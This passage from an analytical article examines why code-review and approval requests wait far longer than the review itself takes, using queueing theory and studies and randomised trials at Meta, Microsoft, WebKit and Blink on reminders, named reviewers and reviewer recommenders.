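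When two causes apply to the same hour, the method assigns it to whichever comes first on the list, so the causes add up to the total. *Kronos* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the software version, justifies putting batching first on the grounds that nobody, on duty or not, can start an incomplete batch. But this order means that a night during which a batch was filling up counts as batching, even if the clerk was asleep and removing the batch would not have saved that time.

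The method's measured shares come from a metal-parts factory's log of 225 cases and 4,503 steps. In the doctoral thesis *Data-Driven Analysis and Optimization of Waiting Times in Business Processes*, Lashkevich (2024) puts the active share there at 5.9%.

| Cause | Share of waiting | Active share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person or machine off duty | 54.4% | 12.2% |
| Batching | 25.4% | 7.8% |
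| Later items went first | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Outside causes | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Busy with earlier items | 4.2% | 6.1% |

The 12.2% is Lashkevich's figure, and the rest of the last column is calculated from the other shares. In an earlier analysis of the same log, the active share was 6.81% and the causes of waiting were similar, with 57% due to unavailability and 22% to batching.

Removing off-duty hours is roughly the same as measuring in office hours instead of calendar time. The factory's active share would then be around 12%, with some error from nights that the method counted as batching. Waiting would still take up far more time than active work.

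Contention, meaning that people or machines were busy with earlier items, caused only 4.2% of the factory's waiting, though that may not hold elsewhere. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025), which predicts how running cases will develop, models only waiting caused by contention or by people and machines being unavailable, on the grounds that these account for a significant portion of waiting. In the factory they accounted for 59%, nearly all of it from unavailability.

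The longest wait in the factory log was at the quality check for turned and milled parts. Items often went through this check twice in a row, and the waits between the two checks added up to about 1,101 days across all cases. Off-duty time accounted for 55% of that. These waits are perhaps the most relevant in the log because inspecting someone else's work is closer to approval than cutting metal is, but they come from one factory.

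Lashkevich and colleagues tested the method's ability to identify causes of waiting on 32 simulated logs of a loan process in which they had planted known causes. It found every planted cause, but also reported 17 that they had not planted. Eight of the 17 were false reports of unavailability. The method infers people's working hours from the times at which they appear in the log, so it can wrongly classify someone who appears only occasionally as off duty.

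This would be a serious problem for approvals. A manager who signs two purchase orders a day, or an engineer who reviews code for a few minutes between other tasks, appears only briefly in the approval log, which doesn't show the rest of their work. Lashkevich warns that the method can confuse unavailability with outside causes when people work on several processes or for only a few minutes a day. The method also leaves out any wait before the first step of a case, which could be the entire wait for a request that needs a single signature.

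Research on the causes of waiting is thin in general. *Data-Driven Identification and Analysis of Waiting Times in Business Processes* (Ali, Milani and Dumas, 2025) surveys techniques for analyzing waiting times and finds that few handle several causes together and that empirically validated ones are lacking.

### Is work active for only 15% of its elapsed time?

Advice on managing software teams often includes the claim that a piece of work is active for only about 15% of its elapsed time. This ratio, the time spent working on an item divided by the total time it took to finish, is usually called flow efficiency. The figure varies by source. *Flow Efficiency*, an online reference page, puts most organisations at 1–5% and good performers at 15–25%, so by its figures 15% is better than most organisations achieve.

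The origin of the 15% is unclear, and no measurement seems to support it as a general rule. In *Our survey says…* (2023), a coach at the online fashion retailer ASOS checked top search results that made claims of this kind and found no data behind any of them. The coach then collected figures for 63 of the company's teams, based on the time items spent in the columns each team had marked as work. The coach recorded each team's lowest and highest averages over different periods of the past year. These ranged from 9% to 68%, with an overall average of 35%. In 25 of the teams, the two averages differed by more than ten percentage points.

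So a particular team could well measure 15%, but that would be unusually low at ASOS. The coach does not believe the ASOS figures are accurate either, because items sit in "work" columns through evenings and weekends, people update the board late, and blocked items are not always marked as blocked. Keeping better records would take time. In the coach's made-up example of a team finishing 30 items in a month, people already update the board 348 times, and recording each wait would add nearly 200 updates.

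The Monday pull request from the first section shows how much flow efficiency depends on how the team measures work. The reviewer and the author together worked for 70 minutes out of 23 hours 40 minutes, a flow efficiency of 5%. Suppose the team tracked the pull request on a board, and the reviewer moved it into a column called In Review at 15:00 on Monday, where it stayed until the approval at 9:40 on Tuesday. If the team counted all the time in that column as work, flow efficiency would be 79%.

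Swarmia sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its documentation page *Flow efficiency* defines the ratio in a third way, as the percentage of business days in an issue's lifetime on which someone worked on it. People worked on the pull request on both Monday and Tuesday, so its flow efficiency would be 100%. Swarmia presents the measure as a guide to how focused a team is, which is reasonable, but it doesn't show the fraction of the delay in which someone was working. Figures from different vendors aren't comparable unless the vendors define active time in the same way.

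The 15% is close to the rough 16% estimate for Google, but the Google estimate covers reviewing alone, so it doesn't support the general claim.

### Repair time is not approval time

The larger difference between tickets and code review is what people are doing when they are active.

| Record | Size | Published figure | What the active time contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo IT incidents | 7,554 cases | 29–41% of the extra time on returned incidents, from totals by Bautista and colleagues | Diagnosis and repair |
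| Dutch bank loans, 2012 log | 13,087 cases | 16–24 minutes of work per small application, by Bautista and colleagues | Completing, chasing and assessing applications |
| Metal-parts factory | 225 cases | 5.9%, by Lashkevich | Machining, packing and inspection |
| ASOS software teams | 63 teams | 35% on average, by a coach at the company | All the team's work on an item |

A ticket's active time usually includes the time spent doing the work, whereas the active share in code review leaves out the time the author spent writing the code. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours repairing a server, the repair then waits sixteen hours for a manager's sign-off, and the manager takes ten minutes to check it. The ticket has a flow efficiency of 34%, about the ASOS average, but the active share of the approval is 1%. A team that looked only at flow efficiency might conclude that waiting for approval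 wasn't much of a problem, although it took up two thirds of the elapsed time.

The opposite error is also possible. If the same ticket had waited sixteen hours for an engineer and the manager had then approved it within minutes, the flow efficiency would be almost the same, but faster approvals would save almost no time.

Few public datasets isolate approval itself, and few logs record both start and end times for each step. One of the ten process analysts Lashkevich interviewed said that "we do not often have processes with start and end timestamps". The Challenge's 2020 logs come closer to ordinary sign-off because they cover travel-expense claims, which an employee submits and someone else approves. The share of time spent on active review can be calculated from these logs only if they record when the approver opened the claim as well as when they approved it.

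## Why do requests wait so much longer than they take to review?

Requests probably wait mainly because reviewers spend most of the day on other work and check for requests only now and then. Competition from other requests seems to matter much less. Similarly, at the metal-parts factory, 54% of the waiting was due to people and machines being off duty and 4% to earlier items. No one has published such a breakdown for code review at the large firms. But queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of how much delay each cause should add, and several studies of code review allow a partial check.

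### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose requests reach one reviewer at an average rate of λ per hour, and each takes a time S to review, with average E[S]. The reviewer's utilisation, the fraction of available time spent reviewing, is ρ = λE[S]. One half-hour request every ten hours gives ρ = 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

Little's law connects the number of waiting requests to the length of the wait:

L = λW

Under Little's Law, the average number of requests waiting (L) equals the arrival rate times the average wait (W). Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, traces the law to a proof he published in 1961. If a team averages 30 waiting pull requests and 60 arrive each day, the average wait is half a day. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in, and a team can use it without timing individual requests. It requires a queue that is stable over the period, because a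 growing backlog contains requests whose waits haven't finished.

Little's law doesn't explain why 30 pull requests are waiting. That depends on what the reviewer does all day. Suppose the reviewer clears every waiting request, turns to other work for a period V, comes back, clears whatever has arrived, and leaves again. The mean wait is then

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)) + E[V²] / (2E[V])

The part with S is congestion, the delay requests cause each other, and the part with V is absence, the delay from the reviewer being busy elsewhere. Scholl and Kleinrock derive this formula in *On the M/G/1 Queue with Rest Periods and Certain Service-Independent Queueing Disciplines* (1983) and credit the underlying result to Miller, who studied such queues in 1964. Their examples of a "rest period" are a vacation, a coffee break, a telephone call and a tool change.

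Modiano's *M/G/1 Queues*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short derivation of the average wait, W. A new request waits for the reviewer to finish any review in progress, and then for the reviews of the requests ahead of it. The first delay averages R. By Little's law, there are λW requests ahead on average, and each takes an average of E[S] to review, so together they add λW × E[S] = ρW. Therefore W = R + ρW, so W = R/(1 − ρ).

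R depends on what the reviewer is doing when the request arrives:

- With probability ρ the reviewer is in the middle of a review, and the average time left is E[S²]/(2E[S]).
- With probability 1 − ρ the reviewer is away, and the average time left is E[V²]/(2E[V]).

Weighting the two by their probabilities and dividing by 1 − ρ gives the formula. The two factors of 1 − ρ in the absence term cancel, so absence adds the same delay whether the reviewer gets one request a week or ten a day.

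The squares are there because a request is more likely to arrive during a long absence than a short one. If the reviewer is always away for exactly four hours, the average request arrives halfway through and waits two hours. If half the absences last one hour and half last seven, the average absence is still four hours, but seven requests in eight arrive during a long one. The average wait is then 25/8 hours, or just over three. Reviewers who check for requests at irregular intervals therefore keep people waiting longer, on average, than reviewers who check equally often at regular intervals.

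The formula is exact under these conditions:

- Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- One reviewer handles every request and finishes each review before starting anything else.
- The lengths of reviews and absences don't depend on each other or on how many requests are waiting.
- The reviewer leaves only when no requests remain, and nothing brings them back early.
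- A reviewer who returns to an empty queue goes straight back to other work for another period.

The order in which the reviewer takes requests doesn't change the mean wait, provided that it is unrelated to how long each review will take. Order can make individual waits more uneven, but hardly at all when utilisation is low. By Scholl and Kleinrock's formulas, picking requests at random instead of in turn raises the average squared wait by under 3% at 5% utilisation. Some of the other conditions are also less strict than they look. *On the Additional Delay in an M/G/1 Queue with Generalized Vacations* gives a formula for the delay from absence that covers many absence patterns, including mixtures of several types.

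### An ordinary reviewer

Suppose review times average 30 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. E[S²] is then twice the square of the mean, or 0.5 hours squared. Suppose also that requests arrive once every ten hours, so λ = 0.1 per hour, and the reviewer checks for new requests every four hours.

Congestion adds an average wait of 0.1 × 0.5 / (2 × 0.95) = 0.026 hours, or 1.6 minutes, and absence adds 16/8 = 2 hours. With the half hour of reviewing, approval latency averages 2 hours 32 minutes, and 80% of that is waiting. The reviewer spends only 5% of their time reviewing, so a manager who looked only at workload would see no reason for a delay.

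| | Congestion | Absence | Approval latency | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 1.6 min | 2 h | 2 h 32 min | 20% |
| Twice as many requests | 3.3 min | 2 h | 2 h 33 min | 20% |
| Reviews take half as long | 0.4 min | 2 h | 2 h 15 min | 11% |
| Reviewer looks every two hours | 1.6 min | 1 h | 1 h 32 min | 33% |

Halving the time spent on each review saves 16 minutes, nearly all of it reading time, while having the reviewer check for requests twice as often saves an hour. Requests would wait as long behind other requests as they do for the reviewer to check only if reviews kept the reviewer busy 80% of the time, which matters more for the output of AI agents.

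The congestion figure assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, which may include too few very long reviews to describe code review. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 6 minutes and the tenth takes 4 hours 6 minutes. The mean is still 30 minutes, but congestion rises to about 5 minutes because requests that arrive during a long review have to wait for it to finish. The lognormal curve that matched Google's review times, scaled to the same mean, gives 34 minutes. That is surely too high, since half of it comes from hypothetical reviews of more than 140 hours, but it is still well short of the two hours due to absence.

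Looking more often would shorten the wait, and in the formula it adds no work for the reviewer. Scholl and Kleinrock point out that the fraction of time spent serving requests doesn't depend on how long the absences are, so a reviewer who looks half as often finds twice as much to do each time. In practice, though, each look interrupts other work. With one request every ten hours, about two looks in three would already find nothing, and nine in ten would if the reviewer looked every hour. The reviewer therefore has a reasonable case for not checking more often, even if an author who waits two hours for a four-minute read may well think the reviewer careless.

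### Why the day of the week matters so much

Nights and weekends lengthen the wait. Suppose a reviewer checks for requests at 9:00 and 13:00 each weekday, and authors send them evenly between 9:00 and 17:00. A request sent in the morning waits two hours on average. One sent on a Tuesday afternoon waits until Wednesday morning, 18 hours on average, and one sent on a Friday afternoon waits an average of 66 hours.

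| Day of request | Mean wait, elapsed time | Mean wait, office hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 10 h | 2 h |
| Friday | 34 h | 2 h |
| All weekdays | 14.8 h | 2 h |

In this example, only the day and hour at which a request arrives predict its wait. Without the 48 weekend hours, Friday's waits are the same as any other day's. Waits then range from zero to twenty hours, depending on how soon the reviewer next looks. An AI agent that sent requests at all hours would wait longer still, nearly 19 hours on average, because more of its requests would arrive during the long gaps between the reviewer's checks.

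Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022), in *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take*, built a model at Meta to predict a diff's time in review, hoping to learn when to remind reviewers and which features of a diff slowed it down. The best predictor was the weekday the author submitted the diff, since a diff sent out just before a weekend can sit until Monday. After they removed weekend time, the other features, including the diff's size and how many meetings its reviewers had, added little predictive power. They gave up on prediction, and Meta's reminder tool uses a fixed threshold instead. They suggested sending reminders near the start of the working day and earlier on Fridays.

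This is good evidence against two other explanations. If reading took up much of the delay, larger diffs should have taken noticeably longer. If busy calendars were the main cause, the number of meetings should have helped predict the wait. A meeting lengthens the wait only if it keeps the reviewer from checking for requests, so a reviewer with five meetings who still checks at lunchtime may be no slower than one with none. The evidence that requests wait because reviewers aren't looking is weaker. The wait would be hard to predict if it depended on when the reviewer next happened to look, but also if it depended on something Meta didn't record, such as how urgent the author said the change was in a chat message.

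Open-source data show a similar pattern. *Predicting Code Review Completion Time in Modern Code Review* (Chouchen, Olongo and colleagues, 2021) proposed predicting the time from a review's creation to its merge or abandonment. Its 50 features described the change, its author and its history, and included the weekday, whether the date fell on a weekend, and the author's time zone. The finished study, *Learning to Predict Code Review Completion Time In Modern Code Review*, used 69 features and more than 280,000 reviews from five projects. The most important features related to the date of the request, the past activity of the author and reviewers, and the history of their interactions.

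Its models beat simple baselines by 7% to 49%, so completion times were partly predictable. This is consistent with the Meta result, because much of the predictive power came from the date, which Chen and colleagues had also found useful until they took out the weekends. Past activity is harder to interpret, because it could reflect how often a reviewer checks for requests, which would fit the formula, or how much the reviewer cares about the project. The plan was also to drop every review that finished within 24 hours or took more than three weeks, because the quick ones might be urgent and the slow ones forgotten. This filter removes many ordinary reviews, including most of those that a reviewer saw on the same day.

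### Do longer queues mean longer waits?

The most direct test of congestion comes from WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari. In *Investigating technical and non-technical factors influencing modern code review*, Baysal, Kononenko and colleagues (2015) examined 10,012 pull requests from 2011 and 2012, after dropping the slowest 5% and the least active reviewers. They counted how many other requests each pull request's reviewer had outstanding when it arrived.

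| Requests already with the reviewer | Median time to decision |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 63 min |
| 2–3 | 90 min |
| 4–11 | 158 min |

The group with the shortest queues had a median of zero requests outstanding and the group with the longest had a median of five, so each extra request was associated with about 19 more minutes of delay. That is a plausible length for a review, and the pattern is consistent with reviewers working through their queues in turn.

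The figures could also arise without congestion. By Little's law, a slow reviewer has a longer queue. Suppose two reviewers each get one request per eight-hour day, and one decides after an hour and the other after eight. The first has an average of one-eighth of a request outstanding and the second has one, although no request has delayed another. WebKit also did not formally assign reviewers. Baysal and colleagues reconstructed the queues by crediting each request to whoever eventually decided it, so a "queue" could include requests that the reviewer had not yet noticed.

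When the researchers repeated the analysis on 8,731 pull requests to Blink, Google's offshoot of WebKit, queue length had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.086). This does not clearly refute the earlier finding, because the test seems to have compared fifteen separate queue lengths instead of three groups, which makes a steady trend harder to detect. Blink's tool also did not record when authors asked for review, so the researchers had to infer those times.

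In either case, long queues were rare. The median queue was empty in both projects, and the average was 0.6 requests in WebKit and 0.7 in Blink. The 51 WebKit reviewers in the data each handled just over two of these pull requests a week. At half an hour per request, that would take about 3% of a 40-hour week, although they also reviewed code outside the part of WebKit the study covered. At that load, waiting behind other requests should add only a minute or two.

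In WebKit, the more active reviewers were faster, which suggests that workload was not the main cause of delay. The two less active quarters of reviewers had median times of 84 and 76 minutes, compared with 46 and 57 minutes for the two more active quarters. People who review often probably check the queue often, though authors may also send more requests to colleagues who answer quickly.

One Blink reviewer was an exception, handling 1,392 pull requests in about nine months, 15% of the total and roughly 35 a week. This person's median time was 91 minutes, compared with 42 for the next most active group. Thirty-five half-hour reviews would fill 17 hours a week, and at that load some requests start to wait behind others. This is only one person, who may have been slow for other reasons, but uneven loads are common, and a team with an average utilisation of 5% can still have one member who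 is a bottleneck. Rigby and colleagues note that Microsoft and Ericsson have both built tools that take reviewers' workload into account when suggesting who should review a change.

### Size affects the wait less than one might expect

If requests wait mostly because reviewers are away, a pull request that takes longer to read should not take much longer to approve. The WebKit data fit this pattern, with a correlation of only 0.09 between the number of lines changed and the time to acceptance. The largest quarter of pull requests averaged 432 lines and had a median time to acceptance of 64 minutes, compared with 4 lines and 39 minutes for the smallest quarter.

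Larger pull requests needed more rounds, with a median of three revisions in the largest quarter and one in the smallest. Each round brings another wait for the reviewer. A request that needs three rounds typically waits six hours in all, compared with two hours for one that needs a single round, even if the reading takes no longer. So splitting up a big change might save time by reducing the number of rounds, not the reading time.

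This saving doesn't show up clearly elsewhere. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) studied 100 popular GitHub projects, ten in each of ten programming languages, and found that the size and composition of a pull request did not influence its time to merge. The result held across weekdays, languages and organisations, and in smaller datasets from Gerrit and Phabricator. Time to merge includes every round, so any effect of extra rounds should have appeared in it. Perhaps other causes of delay hid the effect, since people's schedules vary far more than the size of a change does.

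Google is the main counterexample, because very large changes there waited hours longer than small ones for first feedback. Reading time is unlikely to explain a gap that size, since nine in ten reviews took less than an hour. A simpler explanation is that reviewers saw the large changes and put them off.

### What the formula leaves out

The condition that matters most in practice is that the reviewer clears the whole queue at every visit, and putting a request off breaks it. Suppose the reviewer checks the queue every four hours but has only a one-in-two chance of taking up a particular request at each visit. On average, the request waits two hours for the first visit and another four hours because it is put off, for a total of six. If the chance is one in four, the average wait is 14 hours.

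Skipping a request delays it more than serving others first does. According to KTH's lecture notes *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems*, when the server never interrupts a job, a low-priority request waits for the current job to end, for everything of equal or higher priority already in the queue, and for any higher-priority work that arrives in the meantime. When the queue is nearly always empty, these waits add up to minutes, so a request can fall a whole day behind only if the reviewer leaves without dealing with it.

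WebKit's reviewers evidently chose which requests to handle first. The median time was 62 minutes for requests with the default priority and 226 minutes for those one level lower, although fewer than 1% of requests were in the lower group. Apple's reviewers accepted their own colleagues' pull requests in a median of 25 minutes and Google's in 73, while Google's reviewers treated the two firms about equally. Baysal and colleagues suggest that Apple's developers put internal deadlines first, and that sitting in the same building made them more aware of each other's work. The most experienced quarter of authors got answers in a median of 48 minutes, and the least experienced quarter in 102.

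**Time zones can lengthen the wait.** An author in London who works from 9:00 to 17:00 stops just as a reviewer in Seattle, eight hours behind, starts at 9:00. A request sent at 10:00 in London waits at least seven hours. If the reviewer asks for a correction, the author sees it the next morning, and the reviewer sees the corrected version that evening, London time. Each extra round adds a day, even if both people handle the request first thing in the morning. Checking for requests more often wouldn't help unless someone worked outside normal hours.

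**Several approvers.** The formula is for one reviewer, but many organisations require two or more approvals, and the request then waits for the slowest approver. If each approver checks for requests every four hours, independently of the others, the mean waits, excluding reading time, are as follows:

| People | All must approve, asked together | All must approve, asked in turn | Any one may approve |
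|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 2 | 2 h 40 min | 4 h | 1 h 20 min |
| 3 | 3 h | 6 h | 1 h |
| 5 | 3 h 20 min | 10 h | 40 min |

Asking everyone at once is much quicker than passing the request from one approver to the next, as often happens with purchase orders. But the table understates the wait for large groups because it leaves out holidays and sick days. If each approver has a 10% chance of being away that day, a request that needs all five has a 41% chance of getting stuck.

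**Diffusion of responsibility.** Sending every request to a whole team gives the short waits in the last column of that table only if whoever looks first takes the request. People often don't when they expect somebody else to. Suppose five colleagues look in turn, one every 48 minutes. If each takes a request on sight, the mean wait is 24 minutes. If each takes it only one time in three, the mean wait is two hours, the same as for a single named reviewer who always deals with it. Below one in three, the team is slower than the single reviewer.

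Some requests are never picked up by a reviewer. Nearly 10% of Blink's pull requests timed out without a decision, which Baysal and colleagues interpreted as a polite form of rejection. Some may have been, but when the tool records no reason, we can't tell a tactful refusal from a request that everyone left to someone else. In one of several attempts to shorten the wait, Rigby and colleagues ran an experiment at Meta on reviews assigned to teams.

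## What has shortened the wait, and did reviewers look less carefully?

Naming one reviewer and reminding slow reviewers have both shortened delays in randomised trials. At Meta, neither change measurably reduced the time reviewers spent looking at the code. The evidence for changing which reviewers the tool suggests is weaker.

| Change | Randomised trial | Effect on delay | Effect on viewing time |
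|---|---|---|---|
| One person named when the author had asked only a team | Meta, 12,500 authors | Time In Review down 11.6% | No significant change (p = 0.37) |
| Reminder after 24 hours without action | Meta, about 31,000 developers | Average Time In Review down 6.8% | No significant change |
| More accurate reviewer suggestions | Meta, 82,000 diffs | No significant change (p = 0.33) | No significant change (p = 0.58) |
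| Suggestions that favour less busy reviewers | Meta, 28,000 authors | No significant change (p = 0.75) | No significant change (p = 0.85) |
| Reminder on overdue pull requests | Microsoft, 12,356 pull requests | Mean lifetime down 61% | Not measured |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect at all.

### One named reviewer instead of a team

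At Meta, an author can ask a whole team for a review without naming anyone. Authors often do this when they change code that belongs to another group and don't know who should review it. Rigby and colleagues suspected that diffusion of responsibility, or the bystander effect, was slowing these changes down.

A spring 2023 experiment at Meta split 12,500 diff authors at random into two halves. When an author in one half requested review only from a team, the tool also assigned one person, picked at random from the three Meta's recommender ranked highest. In the other half, such requests went to the team alone, as before. Time In Review was 11.6% lower when the tool also assigned a person (p far below 0.01).

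Faster reading cannot explain much of that saving. Meta doesn't publish the share of Time In Review that reviewers spend reading. If it was 10%, which is near the upper limit estimated for all of Google's changes together, reviewers would have had to stop reading altogether to cut Time In Review by 10%. Reading for half as long would have cut it by 5%, and a trial this large would almost certainly have detected viewing time falling by half.

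Naming a reviewer shortens the wait modestly, perhaps because it settles who should act but not when that person will next check for requests. A named reviewer who checks every four hours still takes two hours, on average, to see a request.

One developer at Meta objected that a reviewer assigned to one diff would have less time for others. Rigby and colleagues checked the diffs that already had a named reviewer and found no significant change in their Time In Review. The check did not cover diffs in the control group that were assigned only to a team. If reviewers put off those diffs to answer requests that named them, the trial would overstate what Meta gained when it then extended the practice to everyone. The overstatement is probably small if Meta's reviewers, like Google's, spent only a few hours a week reviewing.

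### Reminders at Meta

Meta also built a bot that sends reviewers a chat message about diffs nobody has acted on for 24 hours. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes the model that picks the recipients by estimating how likely each reviewer is to comment or otherwise act on the diff. According to DX's newsletter summary of the paper, *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*, the most useful predictors included how long the reviewer had spent on the author's earlier diffs. After a first trial with 15 volunteer teams, Meta let developers opt out and grouped the messages to make them less annoying.

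The main trial lasted 28 days, with about 15,000 developers receiving reminders and 16,000 in a control group. Meta randomised clusters of people who often reviewed each other's diffs, not individuals. Otherwise, reminded reviewers would often have worked on diffs written by developers in the control group, which would have made the effect of the reminders harder to measure.

Average Time In Review fell by 6.8% (p = 0.049) and the time to the first comment or action by 9.9% (p = 0.010). The proportion of diffs that took more than three days to close, not counting weekends, fell by 11.9% (p = 0.004). Two guardrail metrics, viewing time and the proportion of diffs reviewed within 24 hours, did not change significantly. The proportion reviewed within 24 hours would presumably have fallen if reviewers had started to wait for the reminder before acting.

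The 6.8% fall is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.049 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a fall of about 13.5%. The result would not have met the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Rigby and colleagues used in their trials.

The evidence for a fall in three-day waits is firmer. We would also expect an effect there, because a reminder sent after 24 hours can only help requests that are already slow. The five requests in the first section waited 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 hours. If a reminder at 24 hours had brought an immediate answer to the last one, the mean would have dropped from 20 hours to about 7, and the median would have stayed at 3.

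### Reminders at Microsoft

Meta's bot drew on earlier research at Microsoft, where the reported effect was several times larger. Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge*, describe a tool that works in three steps:

1. It predicts how long each pull request should take, from features such as the weekday and the author's past pull requests.
2. Once a pull request has outlived its prediction, the tool checks whether anyone has worked on it in the past 24 hours, and holds off if so.
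3. It works out whether the author or a reviewer is holding things up, and tags that person in a comment, which also sends an email.

Each pull request gets at most one reminder.

The trial covered overdue pull requests in 147 of the company's code repositories. The researchers randomly assigned each one to no reminder, a simple reminder based on the prediction alone, or the full version. Pull requests stayed open for a mean of 197.2 hours with no reminder, 112.6 hours with the simple reminder and 77.7 hours with the full version.

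These figures are not comparable with Meta's because they cover only overdue pull requests, and because lifetime includes rework, idle time with the author and any delay after approval. Maddila and colleagues looked at 200 pull requests that had been open for at least 14 days and found that 130 were waiting for their authors, including 49 that reviewers had already approved. The other 70 were waiting for a reviewer, and 51 of those had not been reviewed at all. Much of the saving therefore probably came from authors who finished their work sooner or gave it up. One developer answered a reminder by reporting a technical failure, then abandoned the pull request within a day, which shortened its lifetime without any faster review.

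The 77.7-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with how the tool works. The tool sends reminders only about pull requests that have been open longer than predicted, and the pull requests the team used to test its predictions had lasted 108 hours on average. Pull requests that got reminders should therefore have averaged more than 108 hours, unless the trial's repositories were much quicker or the team counted the hours differently. The paper gives no significance test for the result, and it gives the trial's length as nine months in one place and 18 in another. Reminders very likely helped, but the 61% figure is too uncertain to plan around.

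Microsoft then used the tool in 8,000 repositories during 2021, and people closed 84% of the reminded pull requests within a week, compared with 82% in the trial. This wider use had no comparison group, so the similar figure doesn't confirm the size of the effect.

Developers readily objected to poorly targeted reminders. Of those who responded to the simple version, 53% marked it as unhelpful, compared with 22% for the full version. Of the 119 reminders people rejected from an earlier version, 86 concerned pull requests with recent activity. One complaint about the full version came from someone who had been on holiday, which the tool could not detect.

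Maddila and colleagues did not measure viewing time. They assume that a reminder makes the work happen earlier without changing the amount of work. They leave the effect on quality to future research, but note that a reminded reviewer might rush, or might do better work because less time passes between rounds.

### Suggesting a different reviewer

Meta's review tool suggests reviewers to the author, who can pick one or enter another name. Until 2022 it relied largely on who had written the lines being changed, so it kept recommending people who had moved to other projects. Rigby and colleagues replaced it with a model that gives most weight to how much a candidate has reviewed and looked at the author's earlier diffs. They compared the two on 82,000 diffs in spring 2022.

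The new suggestions were clearly better. At least one of the top three candidates commented or acted on the diff in 73% of cases, up from 59%. Yet Time In Review did not change significantly.

One reason may be that authors clicked on a suggestion in about 20% of diffs with the new model and 17% with the old, so the trial could have changed the reviewer on only a minority of diffs. A more accurate model is also better at predicting who will review a diff, but that person may not be the one who would review it soonest. Meta does credit the new recommender with a 1.5% increase in diffs reviewed within 24 hours, but an effect that small could easily not show up in the average.

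The second attempt, in winter 2023, aimed to spread the work. The tool lowered each candidate's score according to the time they had spent reviewing in the past seven days, then reordered the top five names. In a simulation on past diffs, this cut the workload of the first-listed candidate by 73%. In the trial, with 28,000 authors, it fell by only 18%, because authors who thought the first candidate unsuitable looked further down the list. Time In Review again did not change significantly.

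That is roughly what the queueing estimate predicts for reviewers with light loads, but it is a weak test because so little work was reassigned.

Microsoft had reported the opposite in *WhoDo* (Asthana, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which describes a reviewer recommender with load balancing. The team deployed it in five repositories because earlier methods kept suggesting the same experienced developers. Rigby and colleagues put the resulting cut in review time at 14% to 21%, depending on the project, and say they could not replicate it.

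Meta's trial differed from Microsoft's, however. Microsoft's tool measured workload by a candidate's open reviews, and Meta's by time spent reviewing. Meta also gave workload little weight, only reordered the top five names, and let the author choose a reviewer instead of assigning the first-ranked person. The engineering team insisted on these compromises because some of Microsoft's reviewers had complained of requests from projects that weren't theirs. Meta's version may have been too cautious to shorten anything. Alternatively, the five Microsoft repositories may have had a few badly overloaded reviewers, like the one at Blink who handled about 35 requests a week, in which case spreading the work should help.

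Rigby and colleagues report that Ericsson tried a similar tool, assessed it by hand on 47 changes, concluded that it reduced neither review time nor workload, and decided against rolling it out. Developers who had used it had mixed opinions on whether it shortened reviews. Review times vary so widely that 47 changes could not reliably show an improvement of 15%, so the Ericsson result is weak evidence about whether Microsoft's was real.

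### Lining up the next diff

When someone finishes a review, another Meta feature shows them a diff that they are likely to want to review next. The team took the idea from video services, which move straight to the next episode. Reviewers often stop before their queue is empty, and this feature makes it easier to carry on.

Meta reports that review actions per day rose by 17% overall, and that people who use the feature perform 44% more of them than the average reviewer. The 44% difference is probably largely because keen reviewers have the most reason to use the feature. The 17% rise is more informative, but it includes comments as well as approvals, so we can't tell from it how many extra reviews were done or whether the wait got shorter. Meta gives no result for Time In Review.

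It gives none for viewing time either, though hasty approval is a more obvious risk here than with the other changes. Someone who meant to review one diff and is now on the sixth may well be reading less closely.

### What steady viewing time can rule out

In the trials that reported both measures, reviewers responded sooner and their viewing time did not detectably fall. This is good evidence that waits can be shortened somewhat without reviewers spending less time looking, but weaker evidence that they looked as carefully.

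A finding of "no significant change" in viewing time doesn't rule out a small one. Rigby and colleagues give a p-value but not the size of the difference or its margin of error. If the standard error in the team trial was 3%, a p-value of 0.37 would mean viewing time rose or fell by about 2.7%. If it fell, the 99% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 10%, or 24 seconds on a four-minute review, to a rise of 5%. If reviewers had started rubber-stamping, the drop in viewing time would still have been visible.

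Viewing time is the total for everyone who opens the diff, which matters when a team is involved. If three colleagues each glance at a request for a minute and leave it to someone else, and a fourth reads it for five minutes and approves it, the total is eight minutes. The total is the same if one named person reads the request for eight minutes and nobody else opens it, but the approver has then read it for three minutes longer. The approver's reading time could also fall without changing the total.

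Even an exact review time for one reader would not measure how carefully that person read. Someone who is tired, or who doesn't know that part of the code, can spend four minutes on a diff and miss what a specialist would have caught in one. So the choice of reviewer matters as well as the time. The recommender that picked reviewers in the team trial had learned from records of who had taken any action on a diff, and a later Meta paper points out that such records do not distinguish shallow reviews from substantive ones.

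That paper, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026), looks at what reviewers did as well as how long they took. An AI model at Meta scores each diff by how likely it is to cause an incident. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5%, the recommendation tool assigned an extra named reviewer. It also warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, though they could override the warning by giving a reason.

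Diffs in this group received more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. "Diff reviewing time" rose by only 0.45%. Paraspatki and colleagues then trained a new recommender that favours people with recent, meaningful involvement in the code. In a second trial on more than 5,000 diffs, the reviewers it recommended left 9.94% more comments than those the old one recommended.

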